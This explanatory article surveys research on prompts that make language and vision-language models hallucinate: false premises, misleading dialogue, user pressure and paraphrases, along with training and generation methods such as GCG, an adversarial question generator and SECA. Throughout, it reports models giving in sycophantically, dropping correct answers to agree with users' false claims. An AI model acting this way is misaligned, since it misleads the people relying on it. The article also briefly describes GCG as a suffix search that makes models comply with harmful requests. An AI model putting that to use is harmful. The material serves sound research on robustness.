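# Training language and vision-language models on prompts that cause hallucinations

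## What is a hallucination-eliciting prompt, and why train on one?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A vision-language model, or VLM, is a language model that also takes images as input; papers also call it an LVLM or MLLM. A hallucination is fluent output from either kind of model that is false or that conflicts with the image or text in its input.

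Some hallucinations come from missing knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess on a hard exam, and argues that training and grading reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Other hallucinations depend on how the user asks the question. The model answers a plain question correctly, but gets it wrong when the input also contains a false assumption, a misleading sentence or a mistaken opinion. An input with this effect is called a hallucination-eliciting prompt, and the same question without the misleading material is called the clean prompt.

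In a simple clean prompt, a VLM is shown a photograph of a green banana and asked what colour the banana is. If the question is preceded by the sentence "Bananas turn yellow as they ripen", the VLM may now answer "yellow", although the sentence is true and has no bearing on this banana. *PerturboLLaVA* (2025), a paper on training VLMs with misleading text, gives this example and traces such errors to the language prior, which is what the model expects from text alone, such as bananas being yellow.

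Adversarial prompt training means fine-tuning a model to answer correctly on prompts generated to make it hallucinate. For the banana, a training example would contain the photograph, the misleading sentence, the question and the answer "green". Other methods don't change the model's weights. Shangguan, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, compare the model's predictions for a misleading prompt with its predictions for a neutral rewrite, and steer each token away from the predictions for the misleading prompt. Fine-tuning is done once, but corrections made during generation can take a lot of computation because they run on every answer. *PerturboLLaVA* reports that one such method for VLMs takes twice the computation of normal inference, and another takes two to five times as much.

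### Two ways of being wrong

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the input. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives an example of the second kind. An article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but in the model's summary, the regulator rejected it. "Yellow" is also unfaithful because it contradicts the photograph, even though it fits bananas in general.

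An answer can be true but unfaithful to the model's input. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, the correct year. Conversely, when researchers deliberately put false text in a prompt, a model that repeats it is, in a narrow sense, faithful to its input. Answers to hallucination-eliciting prompts are therefore best judged against the known correct answer for questions about the world, and against the image for questions about an image.

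Terms also vary. Many papers call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the input and extrinsic if it conflicts with training data or reality. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) treats hallucination and factuality as separate. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. Hallucination rates from different benchmarks are therefore rarely comparable.

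### The parts of a VLM, and what fine-tuning does

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a VLM into a vision encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. LLaVA, an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023), is a clear example, and several of the experiments on hallucination use it or its successors. LLaVA's vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns them into a set of vectors, *Z*. The connecting part, or projector, is a single matrix *W* that converts *Z* into *H* = *WZ*, a set of vectors the same size as those that represent words. The backbone, a language model already trained on text, receives these vectors as if they were tokens, in one sequence with the tokens of the question, and writes the answer.

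Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, keeping the vision encoder fixed throughout. First, they changed only *W*, using 595,000 pairs of images and captions, until the image vectors lined up with the word vectors. Then they updated *W* and the backbone together on 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about images. The backbone therefore brings its language prior from text training, and it processes text and images with the same weights. Because these weights are shared, steadier answers learned in text-only dialogue might carry over to dialogue about images.

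Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case questions paired with answers. At each position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the right one. The quantity that training lowers is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta; v, q, y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid v, q, y_{<i})$$

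The symbol θ stands for the trainable weights, *v* for the image, *q* for the text of the prompt and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for the tokens of the right answer; *y*₍<ᵢ₎ means the answer tokens before position *i*. A text-only model has no *v*. If a VLM gives "green" a probability of 0.9 on the clean prompt, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the sentence about ripening lowers that probability to 0.2, the loss rises to about 1.61. The sum covers only the answer tokens, so the model reads the prompt but does not train to produce it. Leaving tokens out of the loss in this way is called loss masking.

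### Four kinds of prompt

Hallucination-eliciting prompts fall into four kinds. For the photograph of the green banana they might look like this:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| False premise | Is the yellow banana ripe enough to eat? |
| Misleading earlier turn or text | Bananas turn yellow as they ripen. What colour is the banana? |
| User pressure | I'm fairly sure the banana is yellow. What colour is it? |
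| Paraphrase that keeps the meaning | Which colour best describes the banana's peel? |

A false-premise question takes something untrue for granted and asks about something else. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices with 110 such questions, for example about a property of a thing that does not exist. The model made up answers to 69.1% of them but wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. In the same comparison, a Gemma model's rate of made-up answers was 42.7 percentage points lower.

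For images, *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the premise from ordinary confusion between similar objects. One of its photographs shows a newspaper and no magazine. VLMs averaged 97.36% accuracy when asked whether the object actually present, such as the newspaper, was in the image, 77.78% when asked whether the absent lookalike was there, and 43.51% when the question assumed the lookalike was there and asked, for instance, where it was. The averages cover ten models, five of which also ran in a reasoning mode. The image and the pair of objects stay the same across the three questions, so the 34-point drop between the last two comes from the question presupposing the object.

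In the second row of the table, the question is sound but the text before it is misleading. Park, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Dialogue Hallucination for Large Vision Language Models via Adversarial Instruction Tuning*, give an example in which LLaVA answers a science question about an image correctly when asked it alone, but answers "Wood" after an earlier exchange that included the phrase "eco-friendly". They define a dialogue hallucination as an answer that is faithful without the preceding dialogue but unfaithful with it. They note that users can cause one by accident if they chat about the image first. Shangguan and colleagues give a text-only example, asking what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds after first inserting the rumour that watermelons will grow in the person's stomach.

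User pressure can be slight. In one condition in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2025), the user asks a question about an image and suggests an answer, but says they are really not sure. In another, the user responds to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right" and asks again without giving a reason.

A paraphrase adds nothing misleading, and the clean prompt is the original wording. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, contrast "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" with "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" The two questions mean the same thing, yet a model may get one right and the other wrong. To isolate the effect of wording, they kept only the 347 questions that every target model answered correctly in the original form. A model could also pass this filter by guessing correctly, so a few of the resulting errors may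 reflect shaky knowledge as much as sensitivity to wording.

### Where sycophancy comes in

Sycophancy is changing an answer to agree with the user. On a factual question, it produces a hallucination. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives an arithmetic example in which a user writes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks for the model's view. Answering 6 would correctly disagree with the user, while answering 5 would be sycophantic and false. If the user had written 6, agreeing would be correct. Shangguan and colleagues use the term "fawning hallucination" for false answers that follow a view expressed in the prompt.

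Sycophancy and hallucination overlap only partly. Excessive praise for a user's poem is sycophantic without asserting any false fact, and a model can leave a false premise uncorrected without deferring to the user. *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 VLMs in conversations about images in which the user repeated one wrong description, such as "bus" for a train, over seven turns. The models corrected about 56% of wrong identities but only 15% of wrong locations. In the remaining cases, the models may have missed the mismatch, or they may have let it pass because the user's meaning was clear enough to answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of multimodal models, therefore counts an answer as sycophantic only if it moves away from the truth and towards the user's error.

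The line between user pressure and misleading text is also less sharp than the table suggests. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took multiple-choice questions that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic had answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong option, and varied who made it. A claim from an apparently credible outside source changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own belief did, though the user still had more effect than a neutral third party. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. They conclude that factual sycophancy is mostly an excess of a useful behaviour, revising an answer in light of new information. If so, training against user pressure may also affect how a model treats both misleading and good documents.

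### Consistency and correctness

Consistency means giving the same answer to a question whether or not misleading or irrelevant material surrounds it. A consistent answer can still be wrong, as when a VLM calls the green banana yellow both on the clean prompt and after the sentence about ripening.

The common measures treat this differently. The flip rate is the share of answers that change when a user opinion or other misleading material is added, so it counts a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong. Pi and colleagues report a flip rate of 12.36% for GPT-4o with images and 7.5% when a text description replaced the image. The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the user gives a wrong opinion. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects after the user gives a correct opinion.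 A model that never changes its answers scores zero on all three, which is the best possible sycophancy rate but the worst possible correction rate. Pi and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning against misleading users also made a VLM hold on to its own mistakes.

A model that drops a correct answer sometimes becomes uncertain instead of giving a wrong one. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) lets models answer "Uncertain" and counts changes from correct to uncertain separately from changes from correct to incorrect. Without that distinction, a model that had only learned to hedge would appear to have learned to resist the prompt.

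### Training against the worst prompt

The idea of adversarial training comes from image classifiers, where tiny changes to an image, invisible to a person, can make a network misclassify it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a min-max problem. With prompts in place of pixels it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(v,q,y)}\left[\,\max_{q' \in A(q)} L(\theta; v, q', y)\right]$$

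The set *A*(*q*) contains every permitted version of the prompt *q*, and 𝔼 means an average over the training data. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches the set for the version with the highest loss. The outer step changes the weights to lower the loss on that version. The search then repeats, because the updated model has different weak points. The formula is attractive because a small loss on the worst prompt in the set guarantees a small loss on all the others.

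Much depends on what the set allows. For images, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by no more than a small fixed amount, so the picture still shows the same thing. Text has no such simple limit. Liang and colleagues list three ways a search over prompts can go wrong. It can return gibberish, with stray symbols in the middle of words. It can return the instruction "Respond falsely", in which case a model that answers falsely is just following the prompt. Or it can change 24 = 2p into 24 = 3p, which makes the old answer wrong, so training on that answer would teach the model an error.

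Generated prompts therefore need naturalness, the degree to which a prompt reads like something a real user would write in that context. Liang and colleagues require the new prompt to be coherent and to mean the same as the original. Requiring the same meaning suits paraphrases but is too strict for the other kinds of prompt, which deliberately add material. In the banana example, the right answer has to stay the same. The sentence about ripening can be added because the banana in the photograph is green with or without it.

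Solving the inner problem properly is hard because the space of possible inputs is large and varied, as *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out for prompts that draw harmful content out of language models. Most methods against hallucination therefore approximate the repeated search by generating the prompts once, before training. Park and colleagues insert misleading dialogues into the training data and then fine-tune on the result. For *PerturboLLaVA*, GPT-4o wrote misleading text for 160,000 training examples. This approach takes little compute and fits into ordinary fine-tuning, but it loses the guarantee, because the model learns to handle a fixed set of prompts and no one searches for the ones that would mislead it afterwards.

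*TARS* (2025) is an exception that keeps a min-max step during training. It compared three methods on a LLaVA model with seven billion weights. Ordinary training on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers ended with a loss of 0.65 to 0.75 on held-out examples with altered tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the min-max version stayed below 0.5. A third method, which used random alterations, converged unstably. None of the three trained on misleading prompts written in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance, if any, is lost by using that common shortcut instead of a min-max step.

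## Why does a misleading prompt override what a model sees or knows?

A VLM that calls a green banana yellow may have missed the colour, or it may have detected the colour and followed the text anyway. In the second case, the model already has the information it needs, so fine-tuning only has to change how the model uses it. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation, but some of it comes from studies that only observed models, and only the studies that intervened on them can establish a cause.

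### Sensitivity to earlier dialogue

Park and colleagues measured how much LLaVA's answers depended on the preceding dialogue compared with the image. Their Dialogue Tokens Attention Ratio (DTAR) uses gradients. For each dialogue token and each image vector, the gradient gives the change in an answer token's probability when that input changes very slightly. The ratio divides the total for the dialogue by the total for dialogue and image together:

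$$\text{DTAR} = \sum_i \frac{\sum_j \left|\dfrac{\partial P(a_i)}{\partial d_j}\right|}{\sum_j \left|\dfrac{\partial P(a_i)}{\partial d_j}\right| + \sum_k \left|\dfrac{\partial P(a_i)}{\partial z_k}\right|}$$

Here *a*ᵢ is a token of the answer, *d*ⱼ is the vector for a token of the dialogue, and *z*ₖ is an image vector. For a one-token answer, the ratio ranges from 0, when only the image matters, to 1, when only the dialogue matters. The formula does not use the tokens of the current question or, despite the ratio's name, the model's attention weights.

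Park and colleagues used ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, to compare 500 cases in which an adversarial dialogue had made LLaVA hallucinate and 500 cases without hallucination. The mean ratio was 0.37 in the first group and 0.19 in the second. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.935, so a randomly chosen hallucinated case had a higher ratio than a randomly chosen non-hallucinated one about 93.5% of the time. After adversarial prompt training, the means were 0.25 and 0.17, so the gap shrank from 0.18 to 0.08.

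A gradient-based ratio shows only an association. Reliance on the dialogue may cause the wrong answers, but uncertainty about the image could also make a model both more sensitive to text and more often wrong. The hallucinated and non-hallucinated cases may also differ in their inputs, since Park and colleagues don't specify whether both had adversarial dialogues. Even in the hallucinated cases, the image accounted for most of the measured sensitivity, so the results don't show that LLaVA ignores the image.

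### Switching off the heads that copy

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) changed models' internal workings to study attention heads, the components in each layer that move information between tokens. The researchers chose photographs whose objects a model counted correctly on the clean prompt. They then asked it to describe one to five more objects than the picture showed, such as four waterlilies when there were three. They tested LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, each with about seven billion weights.

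When a picture had two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, but they still accepted the prompt's false number in roughly 20–40% of cases. With more than four objects, they accepted the false number up to 80–90% of the time, even describing fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output at every token with its average over all tokens and so removes the token-specific information the head was passing on. They ablated one head at a time and ranked the heads by how often this changed the model's answer from the prompted number to the true one. They then ablated the top ten together (the top three for Qwen2-VL). As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

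| Share of answers to misleading prompts | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| False number, before ablation | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| False number, random heads ablated | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| False number, selected heads ablated | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| True number, before ablation | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| True number, selected heads ablated | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

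Accuracy on the clean prompt barely changed in two models and rose by about four points in LLaVA-OneVision. The experiment therefore supports a narrow causal claim that, in these three models, most copying of a false number from the prompt depends on a handful of heads.

The researchers chose the heads on the counting task and describe no separate set of counting questions for the final test, which could inflate the measured effect. Results from a second task, in which the models described objects after the prompt named the wrong colour, partly address this concern. Ablating the same heads reduced hallucinations from 99.0% to 4.8% in LLaVA-OneVision and from 79.7% to 20.3% in Qwen2-VL, but only from 85.2% to 44.6% in Janus-Pro. Ablation is also a limited remedy. In Qwen2-VL, removing ten heads instead of three cut the rate of successful corrections from 67% to 3%, apparently because it disrupted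 the model's writing in general.

The role of these heads is less clear. After ablation, all three models attended more to the image, which fits the idea that text and image compete. But the most influential head in LLaVA-OneVision attends almost entirely to nearby text, while the one in Janus-Pro attends mainly to the image, so their attention patterns would not have been enough to identify both.

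Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, give a more general reason for caution. They ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B in twelve ways by how much attention each paid to the relevant part of an image. Forcing the top-ranked heads to attend to the correct region helped no more than forcing random heads from the same layers to do so. Results in this test varied so widely between random sets that a single set makes a poor control. The counting study does not state how many random sets it drew, but its result is probably safe because ablating the selected heads cut copying by 41 to 54 points, while ablating random ones cut it by 2 to 6. Random sets also had almost no effect when Kadir and Sonntag blocked heads from attending to the image, a test closer to ablation.

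The location of the heads matters for text-only training. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision encoders but the same backbone, Qwen2. They share five of their top ten heads, and the same two, both in the first layer, rank highest in each. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* infers that the copying comes mainly from the backbone. If so, Qwen2 might repeat false statements by the same route when there is no image, and the prompt would then override stored knowledge. The paper did not test Qwen2 on its own. For text-only models, it relies on earlier studies, some of which compare the behaviour to anchoring, the human tendency to rely too heavily on a number someone has just mentioned.

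### The language prior

Copying accounts well for "four waterlilies" but less well for the green banana, because the sentence about ripening never calls this banana yellow. The model has to supply that step from what it expects of bananas. *PerturboLLaVA* expresses the idea as a factorisation of the next-token probability. Let *y*ₖ be the next token and *v* the image, and divide the preceding text into a part *s* that carries the language prior and a remainder *r* that does not. Then:

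$$p(y_k \mid r,s,v) \;\propto\; p(y_k \mid r,v)\; p(s \mid y_k,r,v) \;=\; p(y_k \mid r,v)\; p(s \mid y_k,v) \;\propto\; p(y_k \mid r,v)\;\frac{p(y_k \mid s,v)}{p(y_k \mid v)}$$

The first and last steps are Bayes' rule. The middle step assumes that *r* and *s* are independent once the next token and the image are fixed. The paper writes the final denominator as *p*(*y*ₖ), without the image, and treats it as constant. It also drops the image from the factor for *s* because it treats this factor as representing language alone. That leaves a product of two predictions, *p*(*y*ₖ | *r*, *v*) from the image and *p*(*y*ₖ | *s*) from the prior.

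An example with invented numbers shows how the prior can outweigh the image. Suppose the image factor gives "green" 0.8 and "yellow" 0.2, while the text factor gives "green" 0.1 and "yellow" 0.9. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, so after rescaling the model answers "yellow" with a probability of about 69%. If training had to raise "green" to 90% without changing the text factor, the image factor for "green" would have to rise to about 0.99. The paper's case for training with misleading text is that the model can then lower the loss only by relying more on the image.

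The argument assumes that two parts of a conversation about one picture are independent given the next word, which is seldom true. It also treats the denominator as constant, but a photograph of a green banana makes "green" far more likely than "yellow" before anyone adds text. Most importantly for training, the text factor need not stay fixed, because LLaVA's instruction tuning updates the backbone. The model could lower its loss by learning to discount any sentence placed before the question, without using the image better. *PerturboLLaVA* reports fewer hallucinations after training, but either discounting the added text or using the image better could produce that result. The factorisation is therefore best read as a motivation for the method.

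Better evidence comes from models' internal states. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten VLMs 493 pictures of objects in altered colours, such as a blue banana, with no misleading text. They trained linear classifiers to read the colour from the models' internal vectors. The classifiers did well from early layers onward and were almost equally confident whether the model went on to favour the colour in the picture or the object's usual colour. So the colour in the picture had reached the backbone even when the answer followed the prior.

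To look for a cause, the same researchers took a model processing the blue banana and replaced its internal vectors in a middle layer with those from a run on a yellow banana. This changed 60–84% of answers from the colour in the picture to the usual colour. Replacing only the vectors at image positions had most of that effect, and in several models all of it, while replacing only those at text positions had almost none. The experiment shows that the answer depends on colour information at the image positions. It does not show how prior knowledge overrides the picture, because yellow was both the usual colour of a banana and the colour in the second picture. No replacement changed an answer from the usual colour back to the colour in the picture.

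*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the prior directly. Models filled a blank in a caption, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", for a picture of women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. The paper scored the prior by how strongly a model preferred its own text-only guess to the correct word. All five models made more wrong completions when the prior was stronger. When Gemma 3 4B followed the prior instead of the image, it still answered 87.5% of questions about who was playing what correctly, but it rejected the false alternative only 16.1% of the time. The 87.5% may overstate how well the model perceived the images, because the correct answer to all of those questions was "yes", and a model inclined to say yes would show the same pattern.

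### Recent models, and how sure they were to begin with

*PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 2,003 questions about 751 images, many of them camouflaged, oddly framed or puzzling. It asked each question without a hint, with a correct hint and with a wrong hint, such as "I see 4 bananas here" for a picture of two. The paper reports answers that changed from right to wrong as a share of all questions. Dividing that share by accuracy without a hint gives an approximate sycophancy rate.

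| Model | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, wrong hint | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73% | 73% | about 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 67% | about 11% |
| Llama 3.2-11B | 52% | 46% | about 25% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 65% | 50% | about 26% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 48% | 28% | about 48% |

GPT-5's results are hard to interpret because its published accuracies with a wrong hint exactly match its clean accuracies in all six image categories, yet the same paper reports that 5% of its answers went from right to wrong.

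Results also vary widely between kinds of image, which the averages don't show. On the puzzles, Qwen-VL-Max scored 43% without a hint, 100% with a correct hint and 3% with a wrong one, so it was almost entirely repeating the user. On questions about text in images, where it scored 79% without a hint, a wrong hint lowered its score by only two points. Similarly, in the counting study, as the number of objects rose, the models became less confident on the clean prompt and more likely to accept a false number. The correlation between initial probabilities and going along with the prompt was moderate for Janus-Pro (0.46) and Qwen2-VL (0.37) but weak for LLaVA-OneVision (0.10).

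Relying on text when an image is hard to read isn't always a mistake. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between images and text, warns against assuming that a model should always trust the image over the text, since real images can be ambiguous, of poor quality or deceptive. In such cases a model may do better to point out the disagreement or ask for clarification.

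Newer models remain vulnerable to misleading prompts. *Talked Out of the Truth* tested five of them on questions about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes, counting only questions the model had first answered correctly. The user asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways: as a flat statement, as a belief, with conviction, with a claim of authority or by appeal to what others think. In the two-turn version, the model answered first and the user then objected.

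| Sycophancy rate | Flat statement, one turn | Mean of all five, one turn | Mean of all five, two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 78.9% | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 60.4% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 30.8% | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral-Small-4 | 66.8% | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 52.7% | 36.9% | 10.8% |

These rates do not show that models have become worse since GPT-5, because the questions and forms of pressure differ from those in *PENDULUM*. Several of the five models are also smaller versions in their families, and developers have since released stronger models. For every model except Mistral-Small-4, a flat statement did more damage in a single turn than any other form of pressure. This fits the view of Shapira and colleagues that models treat a claim in the prompt largely as information. If models were mainly deferring to the user's status,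 we would expect authority to have a stronger effect.

The pathology questions produced the highest rates, but they are also where it is least certain that the prompt overrode what the model saw. The models initially got only 79 to 99 of the 150 yes-or-no questions right. If a model guesses with even odds whenever it doesn't know the answer, it should make about as many lucky guesses as errors. On that assumption, more than half of each model's correct answers were lucky guesses, and the user had little knowledge to override.

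An intervention in the same study also supports this. The researchers took questions on which a model had given in under all five kinds of pressure. They kept the user's claim but replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, then let it answer again. In the three models where this was possible, the replacement restored the correct answer on 79.2% of the questions about mathematical figures but only 31.4% of those about pathology images. This means that pressure caused most of the errors on the mathematical figures by changing the reasoning, while on the pathology images the models usually answered wrongly even with their own correct reasoning in front of them.

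## How are prompts that cause hallucinations generated and kept natural?

Testing a model takes a few hundred misleading prompts, but fine-tuning one can take tens of thousands, so researchers generate them automatically. Some methods search for a prompt that changes a particular model's answer. This can find very effective prompts, but without constraints it may return text that no user would write. Other methods instruct a language model to write something misleading. The resulting prompts are readable, but they may not mislead the target model, since these methods don't test them.

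### Searches over tokens

Early automatic searches changed a prompt token by token. AdvPrompt, from 2023, looked for prompts that make a model write nonsense. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from the same year, looked for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of the request. GCG uses the gradient of the loss on a target reply to estimate which token swaps in the string would make that reply more likely. It tries the most promising swaps, keeps the best and repeats. Hallucination Attack, also from 2023, used this kind of search to draw out false answers. It treated hallucinations as adversarial examples, the text equivalent of the tiny image changes that fool a classifier.

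The loss in such a search measures only how likely the target reply is, so it doesn't reward readable text. Park and colleagues ruled out AdvPrompt and GCG for generating dialogue because the prompts these methods produce can look like random letters. Such prompts would also make poor training data, because a model could lower its loss just by learning to ignore gibberish, which wouldn't help when an ordinary sentence misleads it.

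Token swaps also tend to change the question's meaning. When Liang and colleagues applied GCG to multiple-choice questions, their checking model judged that 96–98% of the resulting prompts no longer meant the same as the originals, so the stored answers might no longer be right. GCG also caused few hallucinations in this test. Llama-3-8B hallucinated at least once in 30 attempts on only 9.9% of questions with the GCG prompts, compared with 63.5% with the clean prompts. GCG begins by appending gibberish, which made the wrong option less likely, and the search never raised its probability back to the original level.

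Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, restricted GCG to more sensible edits and tested it on models answering questions about a supplied document. Their version replaces words in the question instead of adding a string at the end. It considers only replacements that BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words, rates as likely in context. It also discards any replacement that moves the question's embedding, a vector representing its meaning, too far from the original. Across five open models and three datasets, this search turned 0–27% of faithful answers into unfaithful ones, usually far fewer than methods that have a language model rewrite the whole question.

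### The Adversarial Question Generator

Park and colleagues moved the random changes out of the prompt and into the instructions of a second VLM, which then writes the prompt. Their Adversarial Question Generator produces a misleading earlier turn for a target VLM such as LLaVA. The instructions have a fixed part, the template, which reads "Generate an image-related question regarding". They also have a changeable part, the context, which lists topics such as small objects, landmarks, colours and foods. Each round has five steps:

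1. The generator adds random noise to the embeddings of the context and leaves the template alone.
2. The second VLM receives the image and these altered instructions, and writes a question. A VLM's answer to that question completes the exchange.
3. The target VLM answers the real question with this exchange placed before it.
4. The generator compares the answer with the reference answer using CIDEr, a score for image captions. CIDEr measures how many word sequences two texts share and gives rarer sequences more weight. The loss is CIDEr with a minus sign, so it rises as the answer moves away from the reference.
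5. If the loss is higher than the best so far, the generator keeps the noise and starts the next round from the altered context. Otherwise it discards the noise.

The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of one tenth of the average distance between the embeddings of all possible tokens. The altered vectors don't have to match any real word, but the second VLM still responds with ordinary sentences, which keeps the questions readable. The search needs only the target's answers, not its weights or gradients.

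Suppose the real task is to describe a photograph of a green banana on a table. With no earlier dialogue, the target's caption has a CIDEr score of 1.2, so the best loss starts at −1.2. Three rounds might then go as follows, with invented questions and scores:

| Round | Question from the second VLM | CIDEr | Loss | Best loss before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the table made of? | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | Discard the noise |
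| 2 | Which countries grow the most bananas? | 0.9 | −0.9 | −1.2 | Keep it; best is now −0.9 |
| 3 | How can you tell when a banana is ripe? | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | Keep it; best is now −0.4 |

The published pseudocode has an error. It sets the best loss to 0 at the start and accepts a change only if the new loss is higher. CIDEr is never negative, so the loss can never exceed 0, and the search as printed would reject every change. The starting value must be below 0, for example the negated score of the clean answer. Park and colleagues report that the loss rose over successive steps, so the code they ran presumably used a lower starting value.

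CIDEr is also an imperfect sign of hallucination because it compares wording, not truth. In one of the paper's captioning examples, the word "candy" in the earlier dialogue kept LLaVA from using "lollipop". That lowers the overlap with a reference caption that says "lollipop", although a lollipop is candy. The score also guides the search poorly when answers are one word long. "Yellow" and "brown" both share nothing with "green", so the loss jumps to its maximum as soon as the answer changes, without first showing whether a question is getting closer to changing it.

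To test whether the search was necessary, Park and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write a question and answer that would make a VLM hallucinate on a given target question. They placed each question and answer before its target question and tested LLaVA-v1.5. The table shows accuracy for OKVQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, and CIDEr for three captioning datasets.

| Dataset | No earlier dialogue | GPT-4's questions | Generator's questions |
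|---|---|---|---|
| OKVQA | 54.8 | 54.4 | 48.4 |
| NoCaps | 42.1 | 41.0 | 35.8 |
| Flickr30k | 31.0 | 28.3 | 19.9 |
| WHOOPS | 39.7 | 42.3 | 34.8 |

GPT-4's questions did little harm and raised the score on WHOOPS, a set of deliberately strange images. But the comparison favours the generator, which tried many questions on a VLM and kept the most damaging ones. As described, the GPT-4 procedure has no such feedback. A fairer test would let GPT-4 write as many questions as the generator tries and keep the most damaging ones. The search also matters less for some models, such as InstructBLIP, another VLM. Ten stock questions that suit any image lowered its captioning scores by an average of 52.8%, compared with 59.6% for the generated questions.

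Park and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's questions sound more natural, and their examples support this. One figure has two images, one of a row of boats and crabs and one of a man receiving a purple blood transfusion. The generator's question in that figure is "Can you explain the difference between a carrot and a carrot seed?" Another generated question asks the model to take a creative photo of a hot dog. Both are grammatical, but the first has nothing to do with either image, and the second is strange to ask of a model that only answers in text. The template's instruction is to write a question about the image, but no step in the search checks that the second VLM has done so.

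### Searching over rewordings

SECA, the method that Liang and colleagues introduced, searches over complete rewordings of a question. Let *x*₀ be the original question, *x* a rewording and *y*\* the letter of the most likely wrong option. SECA looks for the rewording that makes the target model most likely to choose that letter:

$$\max_{x}\; \log P(y^* \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{SE}(x, x_0) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; x \in X$$

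SE equals 1 if the two questions are equivalent. *X* is the set of prompts that a language model, called the proposer, writes when asked to reword a question. SECA treats every prompt in this set as coherent because language models learn from human writing.

The search begins with copies of the original question. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small and cheap model, proposes several rewordings of each copy, following randomly chosen style instructions to vary the results. The target model then scores them. If a rewording makes the wrong letter more likely than the best one so far does, GPT-4.1-Mini, a stronger model, checks it. SECA keeps the most effective rewordings that pass and starts the next round from them. Checking comes last because the stronger model costs more, and most proposals never reach it. For most target models, progress levelled off within 30 rounds.

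GPT-4.1-Mini accepts a rewording only if it and the original question imply each other, and if it adds no information, omits nothing essential, keeps the meaning and has the same correct answer. GPT-4.1-Mini receives the correct answer to make the judgement easier. These conditions exclude a change from 24 = 2p to 24 = 3p, which a test of general similarity might let through.

| Questions with at least one hallucination in 30 attempts | Clean prompt | SECA |
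|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

The test used only questions that the models got right in their original form, so the high rates for the clean prompts on the Llama models presumably reflect random sampling, since a model will sometimes pick a less likely letter over 30 attempts. SECA therefore accounts for the difference between the columns, which is 18 to 32 percentage points.

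The successful rewordings were usually longer than the originals and used more varied vocabulary. Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra wording obscures the question. Training prompts found by this search may therefore tend to be wordy, even when each one is coherent, while many real users write short questions.

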